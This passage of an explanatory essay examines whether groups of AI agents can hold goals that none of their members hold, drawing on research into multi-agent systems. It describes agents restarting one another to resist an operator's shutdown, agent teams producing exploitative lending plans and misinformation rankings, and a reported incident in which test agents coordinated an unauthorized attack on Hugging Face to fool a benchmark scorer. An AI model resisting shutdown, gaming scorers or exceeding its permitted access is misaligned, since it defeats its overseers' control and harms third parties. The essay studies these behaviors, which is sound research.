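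A system of a coordinator and workers can easily meet the conditions for agency, but it is less likely to have a goal that none of its components has, because the coordinator's context contains the plan. Genewein and colleagues think AI groups may be able to centralize more than human organizations do. People exchange information slowly, so large organizations need layers of managers, whereas an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee. The more a system relies on such a coordinator, the more likely it is that an engineer can read the system's goals in one place.

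Like the clerk at the medicines agency, the coordinator might also just collect findings from specialists who settle separate reasons, and issue the decision that follows. Then no model needs to have judged the decision as a whole. But Genewein and colleagues note that specialization in current AI groups is often superficial, because the workers are the same general-purpose model with different prompts. A model prompted to act as the agency's chemist could probably give a sensible opinion on the whole drug if someone showed it the trial results.

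Trading agents are the least likely of the three to count as one agent. Genewein and colleagues describe possible economies of AI agents that coordinate through auctions and prices and solve problems that no participant fully understands. In such a market, the price of memory can represent how scarce memory is, and agents will use less of it when the price rises. The market therefore has something like a belief about scarcity, but it has nothing like a desire, because nothing in it specifies how much memory there should be.

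Hammond and colleagues describe the crash of May 6, 2010, when the U.S. stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes as automated traders reacted to one another. Later studies concluded that these traders had contributed to the crash but not caused it. A temporary halt in trading can interrupt a feedback loop like this one, whereas a person who wants to sell and finds the exchange closed will look for a buyer elsewhere. This difference is a reason to doubt that the market was trying to get rid of its shares, though an observer might have described it that way.

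### How AI systems differ from human groups

Unlike three judges with different educations, three instances of the same model have the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes. If they also have the same prompt and choose their words without any randomness, they will give identical answers, and their majorities can't conflict. But Hammond and colleagues warn that instability could become much worse if a handful of models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents.

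Developers can make instances less alike by giving them different roles, such as looking for waste, broken rules or harm to other users. But this can bring the conflict back, as it does among human specialists who each find fault only in their own field.

Shared weights also make it harder to tell whether a group's components lack a goal that the group seems to have. Suppose training has given a model a slight tendency to reserve more computing power than it needs. No prompt mentions this and no instance writes it down, but a thousand instances together fill a data center. The tendency is in the weights that all the instances share, but someone who read only their messages might conclude that the group had a goal that none of its components had. Researchers are developing interpretability methods, which try to infer a model's goals from its internal states, but Hammond and colleagues caution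 that these methods might not easily apply to the goals of a group.

Copying makes membership less definite. The U.S. Supreme Court has nine justices, but a coordinator may be able to offset a vote against its preferred outcome by starting two more copies of a model that supports that outcome. If every voter rejects a purchase, that result describes only the instances that were running at the time. Copying also allows experiments that are impossible with people. Nobody can rerun *Fulminante* to see what Justice Kennedy would have done if the defendant had faced a shorter sentence, but an engineer can save the state of a system just before it buys something, then run it again a hundred times with one thing changed each time.

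AI systems also depend on written records more than most committees do. A new instance has no information about earlier work unless there is a record of it, so a system that runs for weeks needs task lists, notes or message boards. A goal that lasts for weeks will therefore usually exist as text. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) discusses a message board that a group of AI agents produced and used in a joint project. The agents treated the board as a source of reasons for what to do next, so nobody could fully explain an agent's behavior from its original task alone. One agent did much of the coordinating but was not the sole author of the plan. The paper doesn't claim that the board met every condition for group agency.

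Written records can also preserve a goal after its purpose has gone. An agent might shorten its notes to save space, keeping "get more storage" but dropping "for Friday's backup". The next instance may still be looking for storage on Saturday because it has inherited the goal without the reason. Similarly, the factory keeps three weeks of steel because of a figure nobody remembers choosing.

### A test for instrumental goals

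Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a definition of intention that covers instrumental goals. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

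The definition applies to means as well as ends. A robot whose task is to fetch coffee may need to get beans, run the espresso machine and stop people from switching it off. It intends all three, because it could skip any step that was certain to happen without its help.

To state this more exactly, let π be what the agent does, π′ something else it could have done, *U* its utility and *Y* a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if, for some π′,

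E[*U* if it does π] ≤ E[*U* if it does π′, but *Y* turns out as it would under π],

and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy this. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome.

Suppose a single agent gains 10 units of utility if it finishes a job on time. It can spend 2 units on extra computing quota, which would raise its chance of finishing on time from 50 to 90 percent. Buying the quota would also slow another team's work, which the agent doesn't care about.

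| What happens | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| The agent buys the quota | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 |
| It doesn't buy | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| It doesn't buy, but gets the quota anyway | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| It doesn't buy, but the other team slows down anyway | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

The agent buys because 7 is more than 5. If it were going to get the quota anyway, not buying would be better, so it intends to get the quota. If the other team were going to slow down anyway, buying would still be better, so the agent doesn't intend to slow the other team down.

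This calculation requires knowing what the agent values, and a group of voting models may not have a common utility function. Ward and colleagues therefore also offer a behavioral definition, which tests whether the system changes its behavior when an observer guarantees an outcome. They show that the two definitions agree if the system does the best it can in any circumstances and changes its behavior only when it benefits from the change.

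In a test of the behavioral definition, OpenAI's GPT-4 was told to make a user say "banana", and that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". The model wrote that it first had to get the user to say "monkey", and once the user had said it, the model moved on to "banana". By this test, getting the user to say "monkey" was an instrumental goal, but it was not hidden, since it appeared in both the prompt and the model's written reasoning.

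The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that the model intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. An engineer could make a similar mistake by telling a group of models that they had already received more quota, because the message would also suggest that they were allowed to have it. Adding the quota to the account and letting the models find it would be safer.

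Ward and colleagues' definition is also difficult to apply to groups, because they consider a single decision and leave cases with several decisions to future work. Applying it to a group means treating everything the group does as one agent's choice, which is reasonable only if a model with one agent is a good causal abstraction of the group.

Even so, the test is useful for judging claims about what a group wants. Hammond and colleagues imagine bots on a social network that gradually shift users' political views, though each bot's task is only to increase engagement or remove unwanted content. They would call this shift a goal of the group if doing so helped to predict what the bots do. Under Ward and colleagues' test, the shift is a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car, if the bots would behave exactly the same way with users who already held those views.

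### Three models and an unwanted purchase

In an invented example, an AI system has to finish a report by Friday, and three of its models vote on whether to acquire spare computing quota. They agree that the system should do so only if it needs the quota, the rules permit it and acquiring it would not harm other users.

| | Needed? | Permitted? | Harmless? | Acquire it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
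| Model B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Model C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The votes have the same pattern as in the pay sacrifice case. When combining the votes, the system follows the majority on each reason, so it adds the order "Acquire spare quota for Friday's report" to the task list.

The models take turns working on the list, and model A happens to reach the order first. It fills in the purchase form even though it judged the quota unnecessary, much as the foundation's secretary wrote to an applicant whose project she thought too expensive. None of the models endorses the goal, and if an engineer gave a fresh copy of each the same facts but not the order, all three copies would advise against the purchase.

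The order still represents the goal and guides what the models do. If the provider rejects the form, the order stays on the list, and the next model that reads it may ask another team to lend some quota. If someone donates the quota first, the next model sees that the job is done and crosses the order off. If the client cancels the report, a model can tell from the order that the quota is no longer needed. With a shorter order, such as "Acquire spare quota", the models might keep looking for quota even then.

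On a functional definition of goals, a model has the goal while it is carrying out the order, because the order is part of its prompt. Similarly, a mover who carries a piano upstairs has the goal of getting it there, even if he thinks it would look better in the hall. The AI example therefore shows that a system can pursue a goal that none of its models endorses, but not that it can pursue one that none of its components has. The task list is also a component, and it contains the goal at every stage.

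*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* also reports a general objection to corporate agency, that a corporation only shapes and carries out intentions that originate in its members. Here, the intention to acquire the quota didn't come from any of the models, which all opposed it. A critic could trace it to the engineers who wrote the combining rule, but they may have intended only that the system follow the majority on each reason, without expecting it to buy anything that all the models opposed.

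The example doesn't show that a system could pursue a goal that nothing in it represents, even if a system can pursue one that all its models oppose. The models had to consider the purchase to oppose it, and their votes led to a flexible search for quota only because the system wrote the result down.

### Removing the order

Suppose the engineers now redesign the system so that each approval triggers a separate action and the system never writes an order. The system puts money in its account with the provider if the models find that the quota is needed, unlocks the account if they find it permitted, and removes a hold on new charges if they find it harmless. The provider automatically sells extra quota to any account that has money, is unlocked and has no hold. After the vote, the system shuts down the three model instances and deletes their reasoning.

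The purchase still goes through, although no record in the system contains an instruction to make it. The switches stay on after everything else is gone, so the purchase, unlike the foundation's grant, doesn't depend on anyone remembering the vote.

Whether a goal remains depends on what happens when circumstances change. The table compares the system that writes an order with two systems that have only switches. In one, the models vote once. In the other, new instances vote every hour and the switches follow the latest vote.

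| Change | Written order | Switches, one vote | Switches, hourly votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider refuses to sell | Tries other means | Does nothing more | Does nothing more |
| The quota arrives for free | Stops | Buys anyway | Stops |
| The client cancels the report | Stops | Buys anyway | Stops |

With a single vote, the system doesn't respond to any of these changes, so calling the purchase its goal seems to add nothing. The system is closer to a mousetrap, which serves a purpose for the person who set it but snaps shut on a pencil as readily as on a mouse.

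The case is harder when the models vote every hour. If the quota arrives for free, models B and C no longer find that more is needed, so the switch for that reason turns off and the system doesn't buy. Under Ward and colleagues' behavioral definition, this change is evidence that the system intended to get the quota. Yet when the provider refuses to sell, the system never asks another team. Ward and colleagues' proof that the two definitions agree assumes a system that does the best it can in every situation, so it doesn't apply here. They also say that the behavioral definition may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems.

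The engineers could make the system more persistent by adding rules. If a purchase fails, one rule might send a request to another team, and if that fails, another might move the work to a quieter time of day. With fifty such rules, the system would look determined to get its report done. None of the rules needs to mention the quota as an aim, since each can specify only what to do after a particular failure. But the system would stop at the first obstacle the engineers hadn't foreseen. The fifty rules would serve one goal, which the engineers had in mind when they chose them.

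### Dennett's chess program

In an essay reprinted in his book *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett tells of a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to chase the program's queen around the board. But no line of the program's code specified this. The tendency came from calculations the rival had written for other purposes. Dennett took this to show that a system can have an attitude it does not explicitly represent.

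Someone who agrees with Dennett could likewise say that the quota system wants more quota if it reliably ends up with more when it needs more, and that there is no further fact to look for in its files. Dennett also argued in 1986 that flexible behavior can come from a great deal of "activity that isn't from the outset 'for' anything", which a larger process then puts to use. On this view, a system can have a goal that isn't written down anywhere in it.

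The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the opposite view. He held that thinking consists of operations on representations with a language-like structure, and that an attitude can cause behavior only if something in the system represents what the attitude is about. On his view, the chess program's representations of positions and rules cause its moves, and the remark about the queen only summarizes the result.

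The best reason to side with Fodor about instrumental goals is that these goals guide the choice of new means. Suppose the provider refuses to sell, and the system responds by borrowing quota from another team, bidding for it at an auction and asking the client to pay for it. These actions have little in common except that each might produce more quota. If the system comes up with them for the first time, and passes over hundreds of actions that wouldn't produce any, something in it must be sensitive to that difference. It is hard to see how anything could be sensitive to it without in some way representing the outcome of having more quota.

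Dennett's program doesn't clearly meet this challenge. If an opponent can profitably chase the queen around the board, the program keeps bringing the queen out when this no longer helps it win. That looks more like a bad habit than an instrumental goal. A defender of Dennett can reply that the program misjudges such positions, and that people also keep using means that don't work. This reply is fair because an instrumental goal depends on what an agent believes will help, whether or not it does.

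But if the program misjudges positions, it presumably gives them scores, and the scores are often too high when the queen is out. The code contains no general rule about queens, but whenever the program considers bringing out the queen, it computes a score that favors doing so, and that score guides its move. The example shows that a system can have a goal without stating it as a rule, but it is less clear that a system can have one without representing it in any form.

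### Agents that keep one another running

Self-preservation is a better candidate for an unrepresented goal. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents might come to rely on one another in a way that makes it an instrumental goal of the group, even if no single agent would show that goal while doing its task.

Suppose one model collects data, another analyzes it, and a third checks the analysis and tells the collector what to look for next. Each depends on another's work, so each restarts the model it depends on if that model stops responding. An operator who shuts down the collector finds it running again a minute later, because the analyst needed its data and restarted it. If the operator takes away the models' permission to restart one another, the analyst looks for another way to get the data and launches a new copy of the collector under a different name. Once the report is finished,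 none of the models needs anything from the others, and the operator can shut them all down without difficulty.

The group resists shutdown while it has work to do, finds new means when the operator blocks the old ones, and stops when staying active no longer serves the task. It also passes Ward and colleagues' test, because the models would not restart one another if something else guaranteed that they would all keep running. But no model needs to have the goal of keeping the group, or even itself, running. An engineer who searched the prompts and logs would find no plan to resist shutdown.

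The goal is partly present in the components, however. The analyst's goal is for the collector to run, the checker's is for the analyst to run, and the collector's is for the checker to run. Together, these goals amount to keeping the group running, so one could say that the goal is distributed among the models, as knowledge can be. What the nurse and the pharmacist knew had no effect on the patient's treatment until something combined it, but these models can keep the group running without combining anything, because each one acts on its own part.

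Some goals are easier to divide this way than others. A group stays active if each member keeps another active, so each model can pursue its part while ignoring the rest. Buying quota after a provider has refused to sell is harder to divide, because the money, the permission and the new seller all have to be compatible. If nothing in the system keeps track of all three, the system will rarely find a combination that works.

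Repeated selection can also make a system better at acquiring a resource that none of its components represents. Suppose a developer runs many versions of a system, keeps those that finish the most reports and makes small random changes to the copies. Versions that happen to end up with spare quota finish more reports, so later versions get better at acquiring it. If the provider stops selling quota, versions that happen to borrow it will replace those that bought it. The developer's records show how many reports each version finished, but neither the records nor anything in the system has to represent the quota.

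Termites presumably became good at building mounds in a similar way. Hammond and colleagues point out that it might be unreasonable to say a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but that people can predict what a colony does by ascribing that goal to it. They also mention a swarm of simple robots, modeled on termites, that can build large structures without central control. As of early 2025, they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those based on language models.

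The developer's versions can find new means only over many generations. A particular version whose provider refuses to sell may fail to finish its report. If anything has the quota as an instrumental goal, it is the larger process that includes the developer's selection. Kenton and colleagues made the same point about a thermostat and its designers.

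## What experiments with groups of language models show

The quota system and the models that restart one another are invented examples, but researchers have also studied real groups of language models that do things the same models don't do alone. Researchers can often read what the members wrote as they worked, which lets them ask whether most members lacked the group's attitude, none had it, all rejected it, or nothing in the group represented it.

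### Teams that propose what one model refuses

One experiment asked language models to act as consultants to a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. The bank's most profitable customers included poorer households and some minority communities, who often refinanced their loans or paid late fees. Anthropic's model Opus 4.1, working alone, refused to help the bank exploit these customers and suggested programs to improve their finances. A team of agents running the same model proposed using zip codes to find households earning less than $45,000, selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators.

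In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting jobs modeled on cases in which U.S. federal agencies had penalized companies. The agents in a consulting team had roles such as cost analyst or web searcher. They exchanged emails, and one wrote the final proposal. In the other two, a team wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. A project manager read the brief and divided the work among coding agents.

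Other language models graded the consulting proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics score measured how well a proposal fit the principles Anthropic publishes for its models. Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher on ethics when it worked alone than when it worked in a team. Single agents refused more often, and refusals earned nearly perfect ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points with all refusals excluded. The teams did better on business value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on the bank's problem, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35, according to a summary by Shen and colleagues on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog.

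After reading the transcripts, Shen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how the teams divided their work. An ethical constraint tended to disappear unless someone wrote it into the instructions for a particular part of the work. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents assigned to search the web or project revenues did so without raising any. Some of them ignored emails from colleagues who objected, then stopped writing to those colleagues. In one software team, an agent approved a plan that maximized misinformation, although it had itself written a more balanced algorithm.

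The medicines agency also divides a decision among specialists, but each reason for approving a drug is checked by a specialist who can block the license. In the consulting teams, often no one was responsible for judging whether the plan was ethical.

The client's request already contained the business goal, and at least the agents that read the request represented it, so these teams did not acquire a new goal. They differed from the single agent in how much ethics they would give up for profit. The single agent's refusal shows what the same model concludes when it considers the whole problem without messages from other agents. This suggests that many members of the team would not have endorsed the plan if they had stopped to judge it.

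The study therefore gives some support to the claim that most members lack the group's attitude, since agents with narrow jobs may have had no view of the plan as a whole. It doesn't show that no member accepted the plan or that all of them rejected it. To test either claim, the researchers would have to show every agent the finished proposal and ask whether the bank should adopt it. The fourth claim is false here, because one agent wrote down the whole plan.

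### A program that contradicts its own manual

One of the news teams produced a stranger result. Its documentation listed minimizing the spread of misinformation among the goals. But its program gave each article a priority of

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence,

and put the articles with the highest priority first. Misinformation made up 88 percent of its top 50 articles, compared with 20 percent for a single agent. The team's selection also drew more views, 4.1 million to the single agent's 2.7 million, because the researchers had assigned higher expected views to false articles. According to Shen and colleagues, one agent wrote the documentation and another wrote the ranking code, and neither saw the other's work.

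The formula doesn't include article views, so the finished program would put false articles first even if nobody read them. Spreading misinformation is therefore not an instrumental goal of the program, though an observer who saw only the recommendations might conclude that the team had adopted it as a means of attracting readers.

The formula may be a mistake. It would make sense for a list of suspicious articles for human moderators to check first, and the agent that wrote it may have had such a list in mind. If so, no agent wanted to spread misinformation, and it is doubtful that the team did. Either way, the rule that produced the result was in a file, where an engineer could find it.

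### How widely the gap appears

The gap depends heavily on the model. This table shows how much lower teams scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With the newer model, Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on two kinds of task. It didn't shrink at all on the third, news recommendation, where Opus 4.5 did better than Opus 4.1 by the same amount whether it worked alone or in a team. Better behavior by single agents therefore doesn't guarantee that the gap between single agents and teams will close.

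Anthropic's Sonnet 4 gave results similar to Opus 4.1's, but the two OpenAI models did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its teams were worse at business than single agents. Judging OpenAI's models by Anthropic's principles is also questionable, so the researchers wrote a second set of criteria from OpenAI's own published rules. By those criteria, teams and single agents differed in only some scenarios. All five models date from 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

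The abstract of an earlier version, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, reported the gap "across all settings", but the later paper claims only that it exists in some realistic scenarios.

Shen and colleagues found that rearranging a team made little difference. Across 90 sampled consulting teams with different sizes, roles and lines of communication, the number of agents told to ignore ethics mattered most. They also say that simple remedies based on review failed to close the gap, but they give no figures. One possible reason, based on their transcripts, is that reviewers in the software teams tended to run the existing tests and approve a colleague's work without comparing it with their own.

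A model grader might give high scores for cautious wording rather than ethical substance, so the researchers had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. The raters, paid members of the public with no special training in ethics, were asked to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the model graders gave 0.85 and 0.42. The gap is therefore probably real, though the model graders' scores seem to overstate it. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study can't show how much raters would have agreed.

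### Conventions that nobody preferred at the start

A population can also settle on something that its members did not favor at first. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both agents gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a record of its last five meetings but no information about the population. Over many meetings, nearly all agents usually come to use the same word.

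According to Flint and colleagues, an earlier study of the game by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had found that populations could favor one word even when single agents had no preference. The later study tested 11 pairs of words on four models and found three patterns:

- **Amplification:** Llama agents initially leaned toward "Mexican" over "American", and their populations chose it more often than the agents' initial preference would suggest.
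- **A bias from nothing:** GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their populations settled on "African" more often.
- **Reversal:** Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Larger populations were more predictable. As the researchers increased the number of GPT-4o agents, the share of populations that settled on "African" rose from 63 percent to 72, then 98, then 100 percent. For other models and words, the number of agents needed to make the outcome certain ranged from two to about 10,000.

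For such large simulations, the researchers measured each model's probability of choosing each word in every possible state, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities instead of querying the model at every step. This was feasible because an agent with up to five meetings on record can be in only 1,365 states. These simulations agreed closely with experiments that used the models directly.

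Agents that start without a preference can still produce a biased result. Suppose two agents each choose word A or B with equal probability in the first round, but choose A 60 percent of the time after a mismatch. Once they match, they keep that word. In the first round, they match on A 25 percent of the time, match on B 25 percent of the time and fail to match half the time. In each later round, they match on A with probability 0.6² = 0.36 and on B with probability 0.4² = 0.16. A therefore wins 0.36/0.52, or about 69 percent, of the games that go past the first round. Overall, A wins 25 percent plus half of 69 percent, or about 60 percent, of all games.

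These two agents are unbiased only before they have played. The study likewise measured a single agent's bias when its record was empty, so a model could test as neutral and still favor one word after a mixed series of meetings. That bias would be in the weights that all the agents share, much like the slight tendency to reserve computing power, which no prompt mentions.

### Whether a convention is an attitude

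People in England drive on the left because others do, whether or not they prefer it. The agents' convention is similar. It resembles what List calls a common attitude, except that the agents know only about their recent partners and have no beliefs about what everyone else believes. The researchers also asked the model to predict what "Player 1" would choose, so even a single agent's "preference" is a prediction of what a player would choose.

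Once a population has settled on a word, nearly every agent uses it, so the convention doesn't support even the weakest claim, that most members lack the group's attitude. In the reversal case, a Llama agent with no history would still lean toward the other word. This is a reason to say the agents follow the convention without endorsing it, but each of them has a record of the word it has been using.

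The bias itself is a better candidate for something that nothing in the group represents. But the share of simulations that end with "African" is a property of many populations taken together, so no single population has it. A large population can also behave as if it had a target. For some models and words, Flint and colleagues found that one convention is unstable, so a small disturbance will lead the population away from it and toward the other, much as a marble in a bowl returns to the bottom. An instrumental goal would require looking for another route when something blocks the usual one, and neither the population nor the marble shows any sign of doing that.

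### Information that is only in the group as a whole

Researchers often describe a group's behavior as "emergent" when they can't trace it to particular members. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that this is too vague to test. They propose asking where the information about an outcome is. For two sources, the information that they jointly carry about an outcome has four parts:

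total = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either source alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. One bit answers a question with two equally likely answers. In each of these examples, the two sources together provide one bit.

| Example | First source alone | Second source alone | Kind of information |
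|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of a coin toss result | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| The result and an unrelated coin toss | 1 bit | 0 bits | Unique |
| Two switches for one staircase light, each set at random | 0 bits | 0 bits | Synergistic |

Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up. Someone has to see both switches to know whether the light is on, because either switch alone gives no information about it. Information that the parts of a system provide only in combination is called synergistic. Riedl and Rosas count a system's behavior as emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

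Exact copies can't provide it, because each tells an observer the same thing as the others.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied the idea to a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the sum must equal a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses, don't know the group's size, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

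If ten agents always guess the same number, their total can only be a multiple of ten. When the target is 53, they will go back and forth between 50 and 60. They can succeed if three of them guess 6 and seven guess 5, but nobody can tell them which agents should guess which number.

In preliminary tests with GPT-4.1, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8 percent. The main experiment used groups of ten under three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona with an occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

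One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group and its members predict what happens next. If *V* is the group's error in one round, *V*′ is its error in the next, and *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, the score is

*S* = *I*(*V*; *V*′) − [*I*(*X*₁; *V*′) + … + *I*(*X*ₙ; *V*′)],

where *I* is the information that one quantity carries about another. A positive score means that the group's error predicts the next error better than the members' separate contributions added together.

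The score can miss synergy when agents repeat each other. Suppose two agents each say "high" or "low" at random, and *V* records whether they disagree. If *V* always stays the same in the next round, it carries one bit about *V*′ while each agent's word carries none, so *S* is 1. But if the agents always say the same word and *V* is that word, the sum counts the same bit twice, and *S* is −1. In larger groups, such repetition can hide real synergy.

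Riedl found synergy under all three conditions, but agents given only the rules coordinated their changes from round to round poorly. Personas made the agents consistently different, so that some regularly guessed lower than others. Only the instruction to think about the other agents also led them to complement one another in ways that helped with the task. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but the two together did. To succeed, the agents had to differ from one another while working toward the same total.

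Every agent in the game knew from its instructions that the group's goal was to make the sum of the guesses match the target. But no agent had to represent the division of work, such as three agents guessing 6 and seven guessing 5. The sailors whom Hutchins observed also found a pattern of work that none of them had planned. Such a pattern supports the claim that a group can work in a way that nothing in it represents, but the pattern isn't a goal.

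Passing the test for emergence doesn't show that a group has attitudes of its own, since the two switches also pass it and have no attitudes. Riedl avoids attributing humanlike cognition to the agents. The measurement also depends on the researcher's choices. Redundancy has several rival definitions. A full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more sources, so Riedl calculated it for pairs of agents and took the median. The method is most useful for rejecting loose claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts.

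### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack it. The agents' messages and reasoning show that this was not a case of a group having a goal that none of its members had, although it could look like one from the outside.

The evidence comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had set up without permission. About 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

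OpenAI had given the agents security problems from the ExploitGym benchmark, many of which turned out to be impossible to solve in the required way. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Once they could communicate, those with impossible problems began looking for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them. They thought Hugging Face might have records showing how the scorer worked.

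Breaking into Hugging Face was therefore an instrumental goal. The agents wanted to learn about the scorer so that they could fool it and pass. The investigators found each of these aims in the agents' own words.

One agent, called PHASEONE[big], worked out the main objectives for fooling the scorer and sent hundreds of assignments to others. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts". It sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.

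PHASEONE[big] also treated the attack as a means to an end. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in its test, and it told other agents to look for a link. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest because the attack no longer served its purpose.

The goal also depended on a false belief. After reading a paper about the benchmark, the agents concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had found their answers. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could have received full marks for answers they already had. They put enormous effort into solving a problem that did not exist. A description of what they did makes sense only if it includes this mistake, which also appeared in their messages and reasoning.

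Most members appear to have both represented the group's aim and adopted it. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. According to Wijk and colleagues, these agents realized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Some took part in experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little left to lose and pressed them to volunteer.

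An agent that ruins its own run to help the others puts the group's aim ahead of the task OpenAI gave it. But the agent knows what that aim is, so the case doesn't support any of the four claims about the aim. The case does show that a group can do things its members can't. The investigators think even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the board's results alone.

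The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites Hammond and colleagues' warning about dangerous "capabilities or goals" that no individual has, and says that such threats have now become real. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that combined capabilities can be dangerous, but not that a group can have goals that no individual has.

The agent that started the main board believed that many others had independently discovered the same way of communicating, but its own messages had led them to it. None of the agents needed to understand how the group had formed in order to pursue the group's aim.

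Early on July 12, many agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Work on the attack then fell sharply. The drop is only weak evidence that the coordinators' plans had been holding the effort together, because so many other agents stopped with them.

The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the material because there was far too much to read themselves. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These problems could affect the estimates of who led whom, but the quoted messages and reasoning leave little doubt that many agents in the group represented the aim.

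### An experiment that could find an unrepresented goal

None of these studies tested whether a group can have an instrumental goal that nothing in it represents. Such a test would have to show both that the group flexibly pursues the goal and that no component represents it.

Riedl's game would be a good place to start, because the agents can't exchange messages or write a shared plan. Suppose researchers limit the game to 20 rounds but secretly add two rounds whenever the total is more than 30 above the target. No agent's instructions mention this. If the group had gaining time as an instrumental goal, its behavior should change in these ways:

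| Change by the researchers | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Few rounds remain | The group overshoots more often |
| They remove the limit on rounds | It stops overshooting on purpose |
| They reward totals far below the target instead | It switches to guessing low |
| They end the game whenever the total matches, then offer a prize for ending quickly | It stops trying to gain time |

The researchers would also need to rule out a tendency that each agent has separately. They could replace most of a group's members with agents from other groups. If the remaining agents still overshoot at the same moments, the tendency doesn't depend on how this group works together. Riedl similarly shuffles the data to break the links between agents.

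Showing that no agent represents the goal is harder. The agents' written reasoning may leave things out, so the researchers would also have to examine the models' internal states. They should first test their method for doing this by secretly telling one agent about the extra rounds and checking that the method detects the planted goal, because a method that misses it can't show that a goal is absent.

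It is also hard to see how the group would learn to gain time. If an agent noticed that extra rounds tend to follow high totals and raised its guess, that agent would represent the connection. The researchers could instead run thousands of games and keep the groups that happened to gain the most time. Those groups might overshoot without any agent noticing why, but they would probably continue to overshoot after the researchers began to reward low totals.

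Researchers should look for a group that switches from high guesses to low ones within a single game, although no agent's text or internal state carries any information about the extra rounds on its own. Information decomposition could help them search for this. If the agents' states carried that information only in combination, and disrupting the combination stopped the group from gaining time, then the group would represent the goal even though none of its components did.
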